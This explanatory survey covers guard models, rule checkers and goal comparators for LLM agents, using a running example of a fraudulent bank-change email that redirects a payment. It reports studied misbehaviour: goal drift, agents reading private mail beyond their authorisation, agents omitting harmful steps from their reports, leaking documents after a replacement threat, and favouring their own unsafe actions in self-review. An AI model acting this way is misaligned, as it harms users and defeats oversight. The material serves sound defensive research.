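Most of the improvement came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. With PolicyGuard, each of the three agents passed all 24, compared with 18, 23 and 18 without a checker. On the 26 tasks that required a change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed two more with PolicyGuard than without it, and the other two models' results did not change in number. Pooled over the three models, the overall improvement is statistically significant, but the improvement on tasks requiring a change is not.

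PolicyGuard's results were weaker in other domains. With GPT 5.4, it added one passed task out of 114 in the shop domain and one out of 114 in telecom. The telecom agent still failed about four tasks in five.

### What PolicyGuard gets wrong

On the tasks that required refusal, the judge passed two calls it should have blocked. In one, the agent claimed that a gift card with a balance of $200 would cover a fare difference of $192, and in the other, that a certain flight was available. The judge accepted both claims, although it was instructed to trust only values that tool results confirmed. The airline's software then rejected both calls, so neither changed a booking. A real system whose software didn't check such calls might have carried them out.

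The checker also missed skipped steps in tasks that ended well. On tasks that required a change, 29.1% of the changes that went through with GPT 5.4 came after the agent had skipped a necessary lookup, compared with 33.8% without a checker. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell much more, from 14.7% to 4.2%.

Some false alarms came from reading the checklist too literally. A customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead," and the Gemini judge refused the change because the answer was not simply "yes". In another task, it required the agent to offer insurance formally after the customer had already declined it. Without a checker, the agent succeeded at both tasks in all four attempts, but with PolicyGuard it succeeded once at the first and twice at the second.

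It is unclear how common such false alarms are, because Kang and colleagues examined only selected cases by hand. On tasks that required a change, the judge blocked 36% to 55% of proposed changes, depending on the model. Many of these refusals were justified because the agent had not yet asked for confirmation or looked something up.

A check by a full-size model typically took 8 to 19 seconds. The average task took 13 seconds longer with GPT 5.4 and 45 seconds longer with Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the extra conversation after refusals. A smaller judge, GPT 5.4-mini, cut the typical check from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds, but the share of passed tasks fell from 58% to 52%. Model charges rose by about one or two US cents per task.

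PolicyGuard does not check the promises an agent makes to customers. If an agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way but never calls the refund tool, the judge does not run.

### What a judge loses by reading less

Kang and colleagues also give a formal argument that leaving out the history makes some errors unavoidable. Let A be the proposed call and H the history before it. Let Y be 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it does not. The probability that the call complies, given everything that has happened, is

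p(H, A) = Pr(Y = 1 | H, A)

A checker without the history can base its score only on A. Suppose its score g(A) is a number between 0 and 1, and its error is the square of the difference between g(A) and Y. The lowest average error that any such checker can reach is then

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with the full history. The second is exactly the uncertainty added by leaving the history out. It measures how much the right answer varies between histories that lead to the same call, so it is zero only if the history makes no difference to the answer.

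For example, agents might make the same booking call equally often with and without the customer's agreement. The history shows whether the customer agreed, so with it p is 1 or 0 and the first term is zero. Without the history, the best score is always 0.5, which gives an average error of 0.25. A checker that must answer yes or no will give the same answer in both situations and be wrong in one of them. More computation does not help, because the input does not show whether the customer agreed.

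The same reasoning applies to any other information a judge doesn't receive. In the Brightwater case, a judge may receive only the request and a proposed payment of $480 to the account ending in 771. The payment is right if that account is on Brightwater's invoice and wrong if it appears only in the fake notice. A judge that receives neither email must give the same verdict in both cases.

An experiment with PolicyGuard removed the messages between customer and agent from the judge's input but kept the tool calls and their results. On tasks that required a change, the agent then succeeded in none of 104 attempts, compared with 26.0% when the judge had the messages. On tasks that required a refusal, its success rose slightly, from 95.8% to 99.0%. The judge could not find the customer's consent, so it refused. A more lenient judge would have approved bookings that the customer had not confirmed.

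The theorem compares the best possible checker that sees the history with the best possible one that doesn't, but a real model may use the extra text badly. This matters for security because untrusted text can mislead a judge that reads it. The formula does not include any harm this causes, and that harm has to be weighed against the benefit of the extra facts.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard with three kinds of misleading text on the 24 airline tasks that require a refusal. PolicyGuard passed 21 to 23, down from all 24, while the agent without a checker passed 16 to 18. This suggests that a judge can read a lot and still be useful under attack. But the test used one model and three fixed texts, none of them adapted to the judge's weaknesses.

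### Both sides in the Brightwater request

The two bad Brightwater runs favour different judges. The table assumes that each judge also receives everything in the rows above it.

| What the judge receives | Receipt to Alice's whole team | $480 to the attacker's account | Route for an attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request and the proposed call | Can refuse, because the request names only Alice | Cannot tell which account is right | Only values that the planner copied into the call |
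| The later conversation with the user | Can also detect whether the user added the team | No help unless the user mentioned the account | The same |
| The planner's reasoning | May learn why the planner added the team | May learn that a notice changed the account | Claims that the planner repeats |
| The emails and other tool results | Little further help | Can compare the invoice with the notice | The attacker's own words |

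For the receipt, the judge needs only the request, the list of recipients and a trusted address book to recognise Alice's address. Giving it the emails as well would expose it to the attacker and add little useful information. An old message about plumbing that went to the whole team might even mislead the judge by making the wider list look normal.

For the payment, the narrow judge doesn't have Brightwater's correct account number. It can prompt the user to confirm, as Chrome tries to do before payments, but the user may not know the number either. The broad judge can detect that the invoice and the notice give different numbers and that only the invoice came from Brightwater's usual address. However, it still has to make the right choice while processing a message that an attacker wrote to be convincing.

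An operator can settle this separately for each check. Code can compare the account number with the one on the invoice, as the Sapien policy does, so the judge doesn't need to read either email. After examining their judge's two wrong approvals, Kang and colleagues similarly suggest requiring the judge to cite structured results from the tools, or giving it a restricted tool for looking up facts. In the gift card case, the judge could then have compared the price with the balance on record instead of accepting the agent's claim. To decide whether a summary is fair, the judge still has to read the original text, as it does for Sapien's yes/no questions.

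### Rules first, a judge for doubtful cases

Running a judge model on every tool call is slow, and most calls are harmless. SafeHarness, built by Lin and colleagues, therefore starts with fast, coded rules that give each proposed call a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the tool, its arguments and any file paths. Deleting a database, for example, scores 0.95. Only calls with middling scores go to a model.

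| Stage | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The tool, its arguments and file paths | Below 0.3, run the call. At 0.7 or above, refuse it. Otherwise, ask the judge |
| Judge | The call, up to 500 characters about the task, and up to five recent steps of the agent's reasoning | Safe, run it. Unsafe, refuse it. Uncertain, go to the third check |
| Cause of the call | The call and up to 1,000 characters of context | If the user's intent caused it, run it. If a planted instruction did, refuse it and restore an earlier state |

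The thresholds stay fixed, but the system can send more calls to the judge. If a filter has flagged some incoming text as suspicious, the next call goes to the judge even if its score is low. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions involved a violation, every call goes to the judge. The 30% limit is meant to catch an agent that keeps violating the rules even though each step looks acceptable on its own.

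With a single agent in the ordinary loop, SafeHarness reduced the share of unsafe runs from 51.2% to 28.7%, while the share of tasks with a meaningful response fell only from 95.3% to 94.3%. In runs without an attack, the unsafe share fell from 47.7% to 31.8%, so the system also prevented some failures that no attacker had caused. When a second agent reviewed the first one's proposals, SafeHarness reduced the unsafe share from 45.0% to 26.3%, but the share of tasks with a meaningful response fell more, from 86.5% to 77.9%.

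These figures are for the whole system, which also filters incoming text, limits tools and undoes changes, so they don't measure how much the combination of rules and judge contributes. Another weakness is that GPT-4o-mini was both the judge inside SafeHarness and the grader of the finished runs, so it could miss the same unsafe action twice. Lin and colleagues compared its grades with fixed rules, but acknowledge that model judges may share blind spots.

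Lin and colleagues say that most safe actions pass at the first stage with almost no delay. Actions the user didn't request could pass there too, because the score measures how dangerous a call looks in general rather than whether it fits the request. An email with a receipt to five colleagues looks harmless, and if it scored below 0.3, it would go out without any model checking the recipients against the user's request. An operator could prevent this by giving every call that sends a message or moves money a score of at least 0.3, though this would add a model call each time. The redirected payment would then also reach the judge, but 500 characters about the task may not include the account number on the invoice.

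## Comparing the whole run and its result with the goal

Every call in a run can look reasonable even when the run as a whole drifts away from the user's goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a temporary subgoal replaces the overall goal. For example, an agent may keep searching a topic after it has found the key information. Suppose the Brightwater agent looks up old invoices to check that $480 is the normal price, finds that the price has risen, and asks three other plumbers for quotes. Each step follows from the last, but the user only wanted to pay a bill and send a receipt.

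A goal comparator checks an agent's behaviour against the user's stated goal. Beyond a single call, it can examine the whole run so far or the resulting state, such as the payments made and the emails sent.

### How drift grows over a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by having agents manage the portfolio of a fictional fund in a simulated stock market. In the main experiment, the agent's standing instructions were to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, but to maximise profits first as a step towards that goal. The agent had to notice when the fund reached a set size and switch back to minimising emissions. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase, up to 64 trading quarters. In some runs they also added emails and news articles that argued for profits.

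They scored drift in two ways, using a baseline run in which the agent pursued low emissions from the start:

drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(run)

drift through inaction = ψ(run) − ψ(baseline)

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in low-emission stocks, and ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in the stocks it had bought for profit. Negative differences count as zero. If the agent invested 80% of its budget in low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60% in the run, its drift through action is 0.2.

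All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and it drifted only slightly through inaction after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. The models generally drifted more through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought the right new stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones. A checker that runs only when the agent proposes a call cannot catch this, because the agent never proposes the sale.

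Length alone does not seem to explain the drift. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, drift fell sharply in almost every case. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift grew with the number of random replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern their earlier replies set, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

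Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure, but many of them continued drift that a weaker model had started. The researchers let GPT-4o mini run a simulation with a temporary goal, then had a newer model take over for ten quarters. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal after a temporary phase of 32 quarters, though a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also did so when the phase was 16 quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings. Models recovered better in a second simulation, prioritizing patients in an emergency room, so the size of the effect depends on the task.

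Coding agents can drift as well. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 requests in a row. In one setting, the standing instructions were to put speed first and skip a repeated login check, while the code contained comments in favour of security. A model judge found no deliberate violations by GPT-5 mini at the first request, but found them in all ten runs by the ninth. A search of the code for the login check showed the same trend. The agent moved towards a value that many people would endorse, but it still broke the operator's instruction, and a test of only the first request would have missed this.

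These experiments all put pressure on the agent or gave it a conflicting goal. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents a tempting shortcut in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. In one of their 648 tasks, the user asks for a follow-up email and includes a contact record that is enough to write it, but the agent also reads private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox. The most capable of the 13 models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, although for 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without overstepping. The researchers designed the tasks as a stress test, so these rates do not estimate everyday behaviour. They also checked 20 tasks by hand and judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them.

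Agents mostly read unnecessary data between 20% and 50% of the way through a run, and more often exceeded the task or carried on too long between 60% and 80%. A comparison with the goal at the end of the run would find the excess work, but by then the agent would already have read the manager's mail.

### Inferring the task from the agent's behaviour

Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, presented a run-level check called InferAct at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. It runs only before actions that the operator has listed as critical, such as clicking "Buy Now":

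1. A model reads the agent's actions and their results, without the user's request, and writes down the task they seem to serve.
2. A model decides whether completing that inferred task would also complete the user's task. If so, the action can go ahead.
3. If not, a model decides whether the agent is still making progress towards the user's task, because an unfinished run will rarely match the full request.
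4. If the agent is not making progress either, the system alerts the user, who makes the final decision and can give the agent feedback.

In one example, the user wanted white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. The agent was about to buy shades that the seller could cut to size, but it had not specified a size. When a model judged the run directly, it approved the purchase. InferAct inferred that the agent was looking for shades "that can be custom cut to size" and concluded that buying them would not fulfil the request.

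The researchers tested InferAct on WebShop (a simulated online shop), HotPotQA (questions that require several searches) and ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). GPT-4 Turbo was the agent throughout. The table shows the macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to how well a checker recognises good runs and how well it recognises bad ones. A perfect checker scores 1.

| Check and its model | WebShop | HotPotQA | ALFWorld |
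|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.400 | 0.612 | 0.609 |
| Separate score for each step, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.531 | 0.624 | 0.628 |
| InferAct, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.544 | 0.649 | 0.644 |
| Direct question, Llama-3-70B | 0.289 | 0.538 | 0.550 |
| Separate score for each step, Llama-3-70B | 0.487 | 0.569 | 0.767 |
| InferAct, Llama-3-70B | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.815 |

InferAct did better in every column, but often only slightly. On WebShop with GPT-4 Turbo, it made 117 errors, as many as the direct question, and scored higher only because its errors were better balanced between missed failures and false alarms. The gain was clearer with Llama-3-70B. Among wrong purchases of more than $60, InferAct missed 13%, while the direct question missed 92%. On 30 recorded runs with dangerous commands or transfers, InferAct with a much smaller model was wrong 11 times, compared with 19 for the direct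 question.

Fang and colleagues also measured how much work the alerts could save a user. They simulated the user with a model that had the right answers and let it review at most half of the tasks. After three rounds of written feedback, the agent's success rate on WebShop rose from 30.0% to 47.7% with the best version of InferAct. The rate reached 57.0% when the simulated user reviewed all the tasks.

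Two features of the method limit its use for the Brightwater request. If an operator lists payments as critical but not emails, the method would not check the receipt. The test in the second step also works in only one direction, so buying a grey bench with metal legs counts as buying a bench, and sending the receipt to Alice's whole team counts as sending it to Alice. The redirected payment could also pass if the model infers that the agent is paying Brightwater's invoice to Brightwater's new account.

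### Checking each call against a graph of the task

The Cognitive Control Architecture, first published in December 2025, supervises a task from the first call to the last. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version under a new name. Before the agent starts, the system turns the user's request and the tool descriptions into an "Intent Graph". Each node is an expected tool call, and each link shows which call must come first. The graph also records where each argument should come from.

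For the Brightwater request, the graph could require the payee's name to match the request and Alice's address to match the result of a contact lookup. The account number would have to come from the text of an email, but code cannot determine which number in that text is right.

Code compares each proposed call with the graph and with the steps already completed. A call that matches completely runs without a further model call, as the email to Alice would. An email to the whole team would fail the address check, and a second payment would find no unused payment node. The system does not refuse such calls immediately, because a task can legitimately change as the agent learns more. It scores them instead, along with any call that code cannot settle, such as the payment:

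score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × contribution + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

All four inputs range from 0 to 1. Relevance measures how similar the agent's stated reason is to the request. Contribution is a model's rating of whether the task needs the call, given what has happened so far. The other two are a trust score for the source of the information and a fixed risk score for the tool. The system approves a call that scores at least 0.8, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user about anything in between. Contribution has most of the weight, so if it is below about 0.71, the system cannot approve the call without asking the user, whatever the other inputs are.

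On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 0.34% of cases, and the agent completed 87.63% of tasks when there was no attack. On AgentLure, where planted text imitates information that the task needs, the figures were 5.94% and 97.5%. A simulated user with knowledge of the task answered the confirmation requests, so a real user who approves without reading would probably let more attacks through. The attack rates also do not measure how well the system catches drift that occurs without an attack.

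### Evidence from outside the agent

A run-level check needs an accurate record of the run. The agent's own account is a poor source, since the agents in the meltdown experiments left many harmful steps out of their final reports. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes the Verifiability-First Architecture, which gets its evidence from the tools instead:

1. The operator writes a specification with the agent's goal, its forbidden actions and the limits that trigger extra checks.
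2. A wrapper around the tools creates a signed receipt for every call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, and digital fingerprints of the arguments and the result.
3. The wrapper adds the receipt to a log designed to reveal any later alteration.
4. Separate auditors, which combine rules, a classifier and a language model, compare the log with the specification.
5. If the run appears to depart from the specification, the system asks the agent to explain itself. A controller can then pause the agent or block its tools.

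The agent cannot hide an email by leaving it out of its report, because the wrapper has already recorded the call. This receipt proves that the call happened, but not that it served the user. A fingerprint can confirm that a stored email is unaltered, but it doesn't reveal the recipient, so the auditors also need the email itself.

The architecture is essentially a proposal. Gupta reports a test of 150 runs with small models, but does not describe the tasks or the misbehaviour that the auditors had to find. The results in the text also differ from those in the table. Detection is 12.4% faster than with ordinary log monitoring according to the text, but the table shows a fall from 21.8 to 11.9 seconds, or about 45%. The false alarm rate is below 7% in the text and 9% in the table. Even if the table is right, a payment could go through long before an alert that takes 12 seconds, because the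 auditors work alongside the agent without pausing ordinary calls.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) applies a similar principle to claims of success. The model must record a prediction before it acts, and code compares the prediction with the observed result to decide what the agent has achieved. Code also keeps the agent's plan outside the model. In tests on one computer game, removing this external plan raised the agent's rate of abandoning its plan from 0 to 100%. But this result comes from only two usable runs, and no version of the system completed a level in 52 runs.

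### Comparing permitted changes with actual ones

A goal comparator can also examine only what changed, regardless of how the agent worked. τ-bench scores finished runs this way, using the final state of the database. A checker can do something similar before an action takes effect by first running the action in a staging copy, a separate copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm.

Let s₀ be the state at the start of the task and s′ the state after the proposed action has run in the copy. Let Δ(s₀, s′) be the set of differences between them, and P the set of changes that the user's request permits. The checker allows the action only if

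Δ(s₀, s′) ⊆ P

Any change in Δ that is not in P is an excess change. For the Brightwater request, P contains one payment of $480 to Brightwater and one email with the receipt to Alice. Suppose the agent does both and then proposes an additional email to the team:

| Proposed action | Changes since the start | Excess change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | None | None | Allow |
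| Pay Brightwater $480 | One payment | None | Allow |
| Email the receipt to Alice | One payment, one email to Alice | None | Allow |
| Email the receipt to the team | One payment, one email to Alice, one email to the team | The email to the team | Refuse |

The checker would also refuse a single email addressed to Alice and the team, because it differs from the one in P. Measuring changes from the start of the task prevents the agent from making the same permitted payment twice. When the agent declares the task complete, the checker can look for permitted changes that never happened. This would catch the unsold stocks in the trading experiments and a receipt that the agent forgot to send.

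The method is most useful for tools whose arguments do not reveal their effects. Code cannot reliably predict what a script will do, but it can run the script in the copy and list the files it changed and the messages it tried to send. The result holds only for that run, because a script that checks the date or detects the staging copy could behave differently in the real environment.

### Describing the goal completely

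The comparison is only as reliable as the set P. The amount and the account number have to come from the invoice, as in the Sapien policy for the Brightwater request. Otherwise, a payment to the attacker's account may still match.

P also has to allow for side effects. Opening an email may mark it as read, and a payment lowers the account balance and may trigger a confirmation email from the bank. A description that leaves these out would cause a false alarm on almost every task. But one that permits "any email" would also permit the team's copy.

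The user may also change the request partway through. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) found that agents do worse when this happens. In tests of function calls, agents often put a new value into the wrong argument. The paper recommends tracking each part of the request and what depends on it, instead of just searching old messages. P would need the same tracking, so that "copy the whole team in" adds the right recipients and leaves the payment unchanged.

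Some harm doesn't change the stored data. If an agent reads a manager's mailbox without permission, the mailbox may look the same afterwards. A checker has to record access to data as a separate kind of change, or leave that access to rules on what the agent may read.

### Building a staging copy

A staging copy does not have to duplicate everything. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), a system for training agents that operate computers, has agents share a base that never changes and gives each one a private layer for its changes. For a goal comparator, that layer would already contain most of Δ.

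Running programs and outside services are harder to copy than files. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that undoing an agent's file edits leaves running programs out of step with the files. Many systems have to replay every earlier action to restore those programs. *Planarian* (2026) counts outside network services as part of an agent's environment, along with local files and programs, so the Brightwater agent's environment includes the bank and the mail server, which the user can't copy. The operator would need a test version from the bank or a simulation of the bank, and an inaccurate simulation would produce the wrong list of changes.

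After the test, the system has to keep the changes or discard them. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) treats each command as a transaction, keeping the changes if the command succeeds and restoring the earlier state if it fails. *ChemWorld* (2026) validates the result of each action in simulated chemistry experiments before accepting it. But a successful command can still do something the user did not want, and ChemWorld's validation checks whether the simulation is sound. A goal comparator would have to replace these tests with Δ ⊆ P, so these systems' results do not show how accurate the comparator would be.

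### Actions that no one can undo

Restoring an earlier state works only if nothing has left the system. Once the receipt has reached the team's inboxes, deleting it from the user's sent folder doesn't remove the other copies or make anyone forget what they have read. Similarly, changing a disclosed password doesn't make the old one secret again. Even a test request to a website can disclose a secret if the agent puts the secret in the address.

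Because a sent email can't be taken back, the checker has to intercept it in the staging copy, compare its recipients, text and attachment with P, and release the real email only if they match. The checker can't use the staging copy to find out how a real recipient would respond, so steps that depend on a reply have to wait until the real email has gone out.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends requiring human approval for actions that can have effects outside the sandbox, including network access and the use of credentials. For the Brightwater request, the user would review two intercepted actions before approving them, a $480 payment with its account number and an email with its list of recipients.

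## Why a model's review of its own plan is a weak check

A user who has to approve every payment and email may stop reading them carefully, so developers often have the agent review its own actions instead. In self-review, the planner checks the action it has just proposed, using the same model and the same conversation. For example, after the Brightwater agent proposes a $480 payment, the harness can add the question "Does this payment serve the user's request?" and hold the payment until the model answers. This requires no second model and adds little computation, because the provider can reuse most of what it has already computed for the conversation.

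Self-review can miss a bad action for three reasons: the reviewer has read the same misleading text as the planner, it favours what it has just produced, and it has the same gaps in its knowledge. Suppose the agent is about to pay the account in the fake notice about a change of bank. When the model reviews the payment, the notice is still in the conversation, and the model is judging its own proposal. If it didn't know during planning that a sudden change of bank details is a common sign of fraud, it won't know during the review either. Reviewing the payment in a new conversation without the emails would remove the notice and the model's tendency to favour its own proposal, but not the gap in its knowledge.

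### Self-checks written into the prompt

A developer can use the agent's standing instructions to tell it to review its own actions. The model then checks each action while any text an attacker has planted is still in its context. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on 600 tasks with attacks, including instructions planted in documents and tool results, false permissions for the agent to store in its memory, and attempts to extract protected information.

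Under one set of instructions, the model restates the user's goal and lists the kinds of tools it needs. Before each action, it must verify that the action serves the goal, stays within those tools, discloses nothing protected and stores no hostile instructions. Other rules cover whose instructions take priority and how to treat the agent's memory. A much longer version includes a check on whether a reasonable user would expect the action. For comparison, the researchers tested a short reminder to treat outside content as data and refuse unsafe requests, which they placed before and after the user's message.

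To measure the effect, a model judge read the agents' written replies and decided whether the agents had complied with the attack. In separate runs with working tools in a sandbox, code recorded whether the agent took the harmful action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or changing a file. The table pools results from five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Added instructions | Replies that complied with the attack | Sandbox runs with harm (of 3,000) |
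|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 124 |
| Short reminder | 14.8% | 76 |
| Rules with a goal check | 9.1% | 76 |
| Much longer version | 9.2% | 71 |

The rules with a goal check produced safer replies than the short reminder but prevented no more harm in the sandbox. With the model GLM-5.1, they reduced the share of bad replies from 27.5% to 2.2%, but the share of harmful sandbox runs only from 5.0% to 4.3%. The goal check accounts for little of the improvement in replies, because the same rules without it reduced the average share of bad replies to 10.8%. Padding the full rules with text that gave no instructions reduced the average to 8.0%, so prompt length may also affect the result.

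Across all four conditions, 291 of the 347 harmful sandbox runs occurred on tasks where the written reply had passed. A safe written answer about an attack is therefore weak evidence of safe behaviour with real tools. This doesn't prove that a model refused and then acted anyway, because the replies and the sandbox runs came from separate calls with different prompts. Tian and colleagues note that prompt instructions cannot enforce permissions, and they recommend access controls outside the model for actions that are hard to reverse.

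### The same action in two contexts

The SafeClawBench tests don't separate the effect of misleading text from a model's tendency to favour its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, isolated that tendency by keeping the action fixed and changing only where it appears. They compared three formats:

1. In the baseline, a new conversation begins with a user message that contains the action and asks the model to rate it.
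2. In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
3. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct in the last two formats than in the baseline. It differs from a preference for one's own style, because an action's style is the same in every format.

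The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four coding and tool-use datasets:

| Dataset | Actions | Question to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Patches (changes to a program) that the model wrote to fix reported bugs | How correct is the patch? |
| Code risk | Patches in which the model followed a planted comment asking for insecure code | How risky is the patch, and should it be approved? |
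| Computer use | Prepared actions in 200 scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails | How risky is the action? |
| Email leaks | Confidential documents that an agent forwarded to outsiders after a threat to replace it | How risky is the action? |

On code correctness, the researchers could compare the ratings with the truth by running each program's tests. They measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones with a score called AUROC. Take one patch that passes the tests and one that fails, both at random, and let R₁ be the rating of the good patch and R₀ the rating of the bad one. Then

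AUROC = Pr(R₁ > R₀) + ½ Pr(R₁ = R₀)

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, it ranked a bad patch above a good one in about 1 of 100 pairs. The error rate rose to about 8 in 100 when the patch appeared as its earlier reply, and to about 11 in 100 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Guessing would get 50 in 100 wrong. Ratings rose more for bad patches, which a reviewer most needs to catch, than for good ones.

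The bias also changed decisions. In one setting, it made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch that followed a planted comment. In the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated disclosing a document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Large reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

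In tests, letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before it rated the risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias weakened in some cases, possibly because the long reasoning made the exchange look less like the model's own earlier work.

Telling a model "you wrote this" has little effect by itself on the model's ratings. In new conversations, the researchers attributed the same insecure patch to the model, to another model or to nobody, and each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias comes mainly from the action's place in the conversation, so a developer can avoid much of it by moving the action to a new conversation, even if the prompt states who wrote it.

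The bias did not appear in every combination of model and dataset, and it was weaker and less consistent on exam questions and essays. Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges, so it is unclear how strong the bias would be in an agent that has worked on a task for hours.

### Why fixed examples overrate self-review

Developers usually test a checker on a fixed set of good and bad actions, because they can label it once and reuse it. But people or other models wrote those actions, and a model shows less self-attribution bias towards them, even when the prompt presents them as its own replies.

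Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate patches written by GPT-5, and its AUROC was 0.99 in both self-review formats. A developer who ran only that test would conclude that self-review is as good as review in a new conversation. In use, however, the model would be reviewing its own patches. When GPT-5 did this, its AUROC was 0.92 and 0.89.

The test can also lead the developer to set the wrong threshold. Suppose patches rated 7 or higher pass, and in the test this rule stops 90% of bad patches. If the model rates its own bad patches two points higher, those that would have scored 5 or 6 also pass, and the rule stops fewer than 90%. In a better test, the agent produces the actions itself and then reviews them in the same format as in production. This takes more work, because someone has to label new actions whenever the agent's model changes.

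The bias sometimes appears even with prepared examples. In the computer-use scenarios, models rated some actions as less risky when presented as their own, although the models had not produced any of them.

### The self-correction blind spot

Models also fail to correct their own errors in simple arithmetic. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 equals 3 when the user had written it, but when the claim was in its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting it.

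Tsui defines the blind spot by comparing how often a model reaches the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot, the relative drop in its correction rate, is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Because the errors are identical, a model that corrects one in the user's message must have the knowledge to correct it in its own reply.

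Tsui traces the problem to training data. Most of the conversations used to train ordinary models contain polished answers and almost no examples of someone noticing a mistake and correcting it. Training one model further on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any further training. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's.

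A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning did not remove self-attribution bias. Tsui's models were still solving a problem and could change course, while Khullar and colleagues' models rated an action they had already completed. Reasoning may therefore help an agent catch a mistake while it is forming a plan, without making it a fair judge of the finished plan.

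Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it does not estimate how often models miss their own errors in everyday use. He also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these as the user's errors, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they could have corrected those all along. They may have missed the rest because they did not know the right answer.

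### Different models make the same mistakes

A different model might have the missing knowledge, but models from different companies learn from similar text and often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of published results on multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they looked at the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

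| Collection | Models | Average agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but once the researchers accounted for accuracy, the difference was only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when their companies and designs differed. If this pattern continues, a stronger reviewer from another company will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will match the planner's.

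Shared errors also affect model judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Taking the majority answer from many models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

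These percentages are evidence against the assumption that two models from different companies fail independently, but they do not measure how often a judge would approve another model's bad action. The tests use questions with a few fixed answers, while an agent can go wrong in many more ways. A judge also only has to recognise that an action is bad, which may be easier than choosing the right one.

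### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose an agent proposes 20 bad actions, and a checker misses 10% of bad actions for reasons unrelated to the agent's mistakes. On average, it lets 2 through. Now suppose the checker shares the agent's mistake in half the cases. It approves all 10 of those actions and still misses 10% of the other 10, so on average it lets 11 through.

In general, let N be the number of bad actions, s the share in which the checker makes the same mistake as the planner, and m the share it misses among the rest. Then

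bad actions let through = N × [s + (1 − s) × m]

The table uses 20 bad actions:

| Share with the same mistake (s) | Let through if the checker misses 10% of the rest | Let through if it misses 1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 10.1 |

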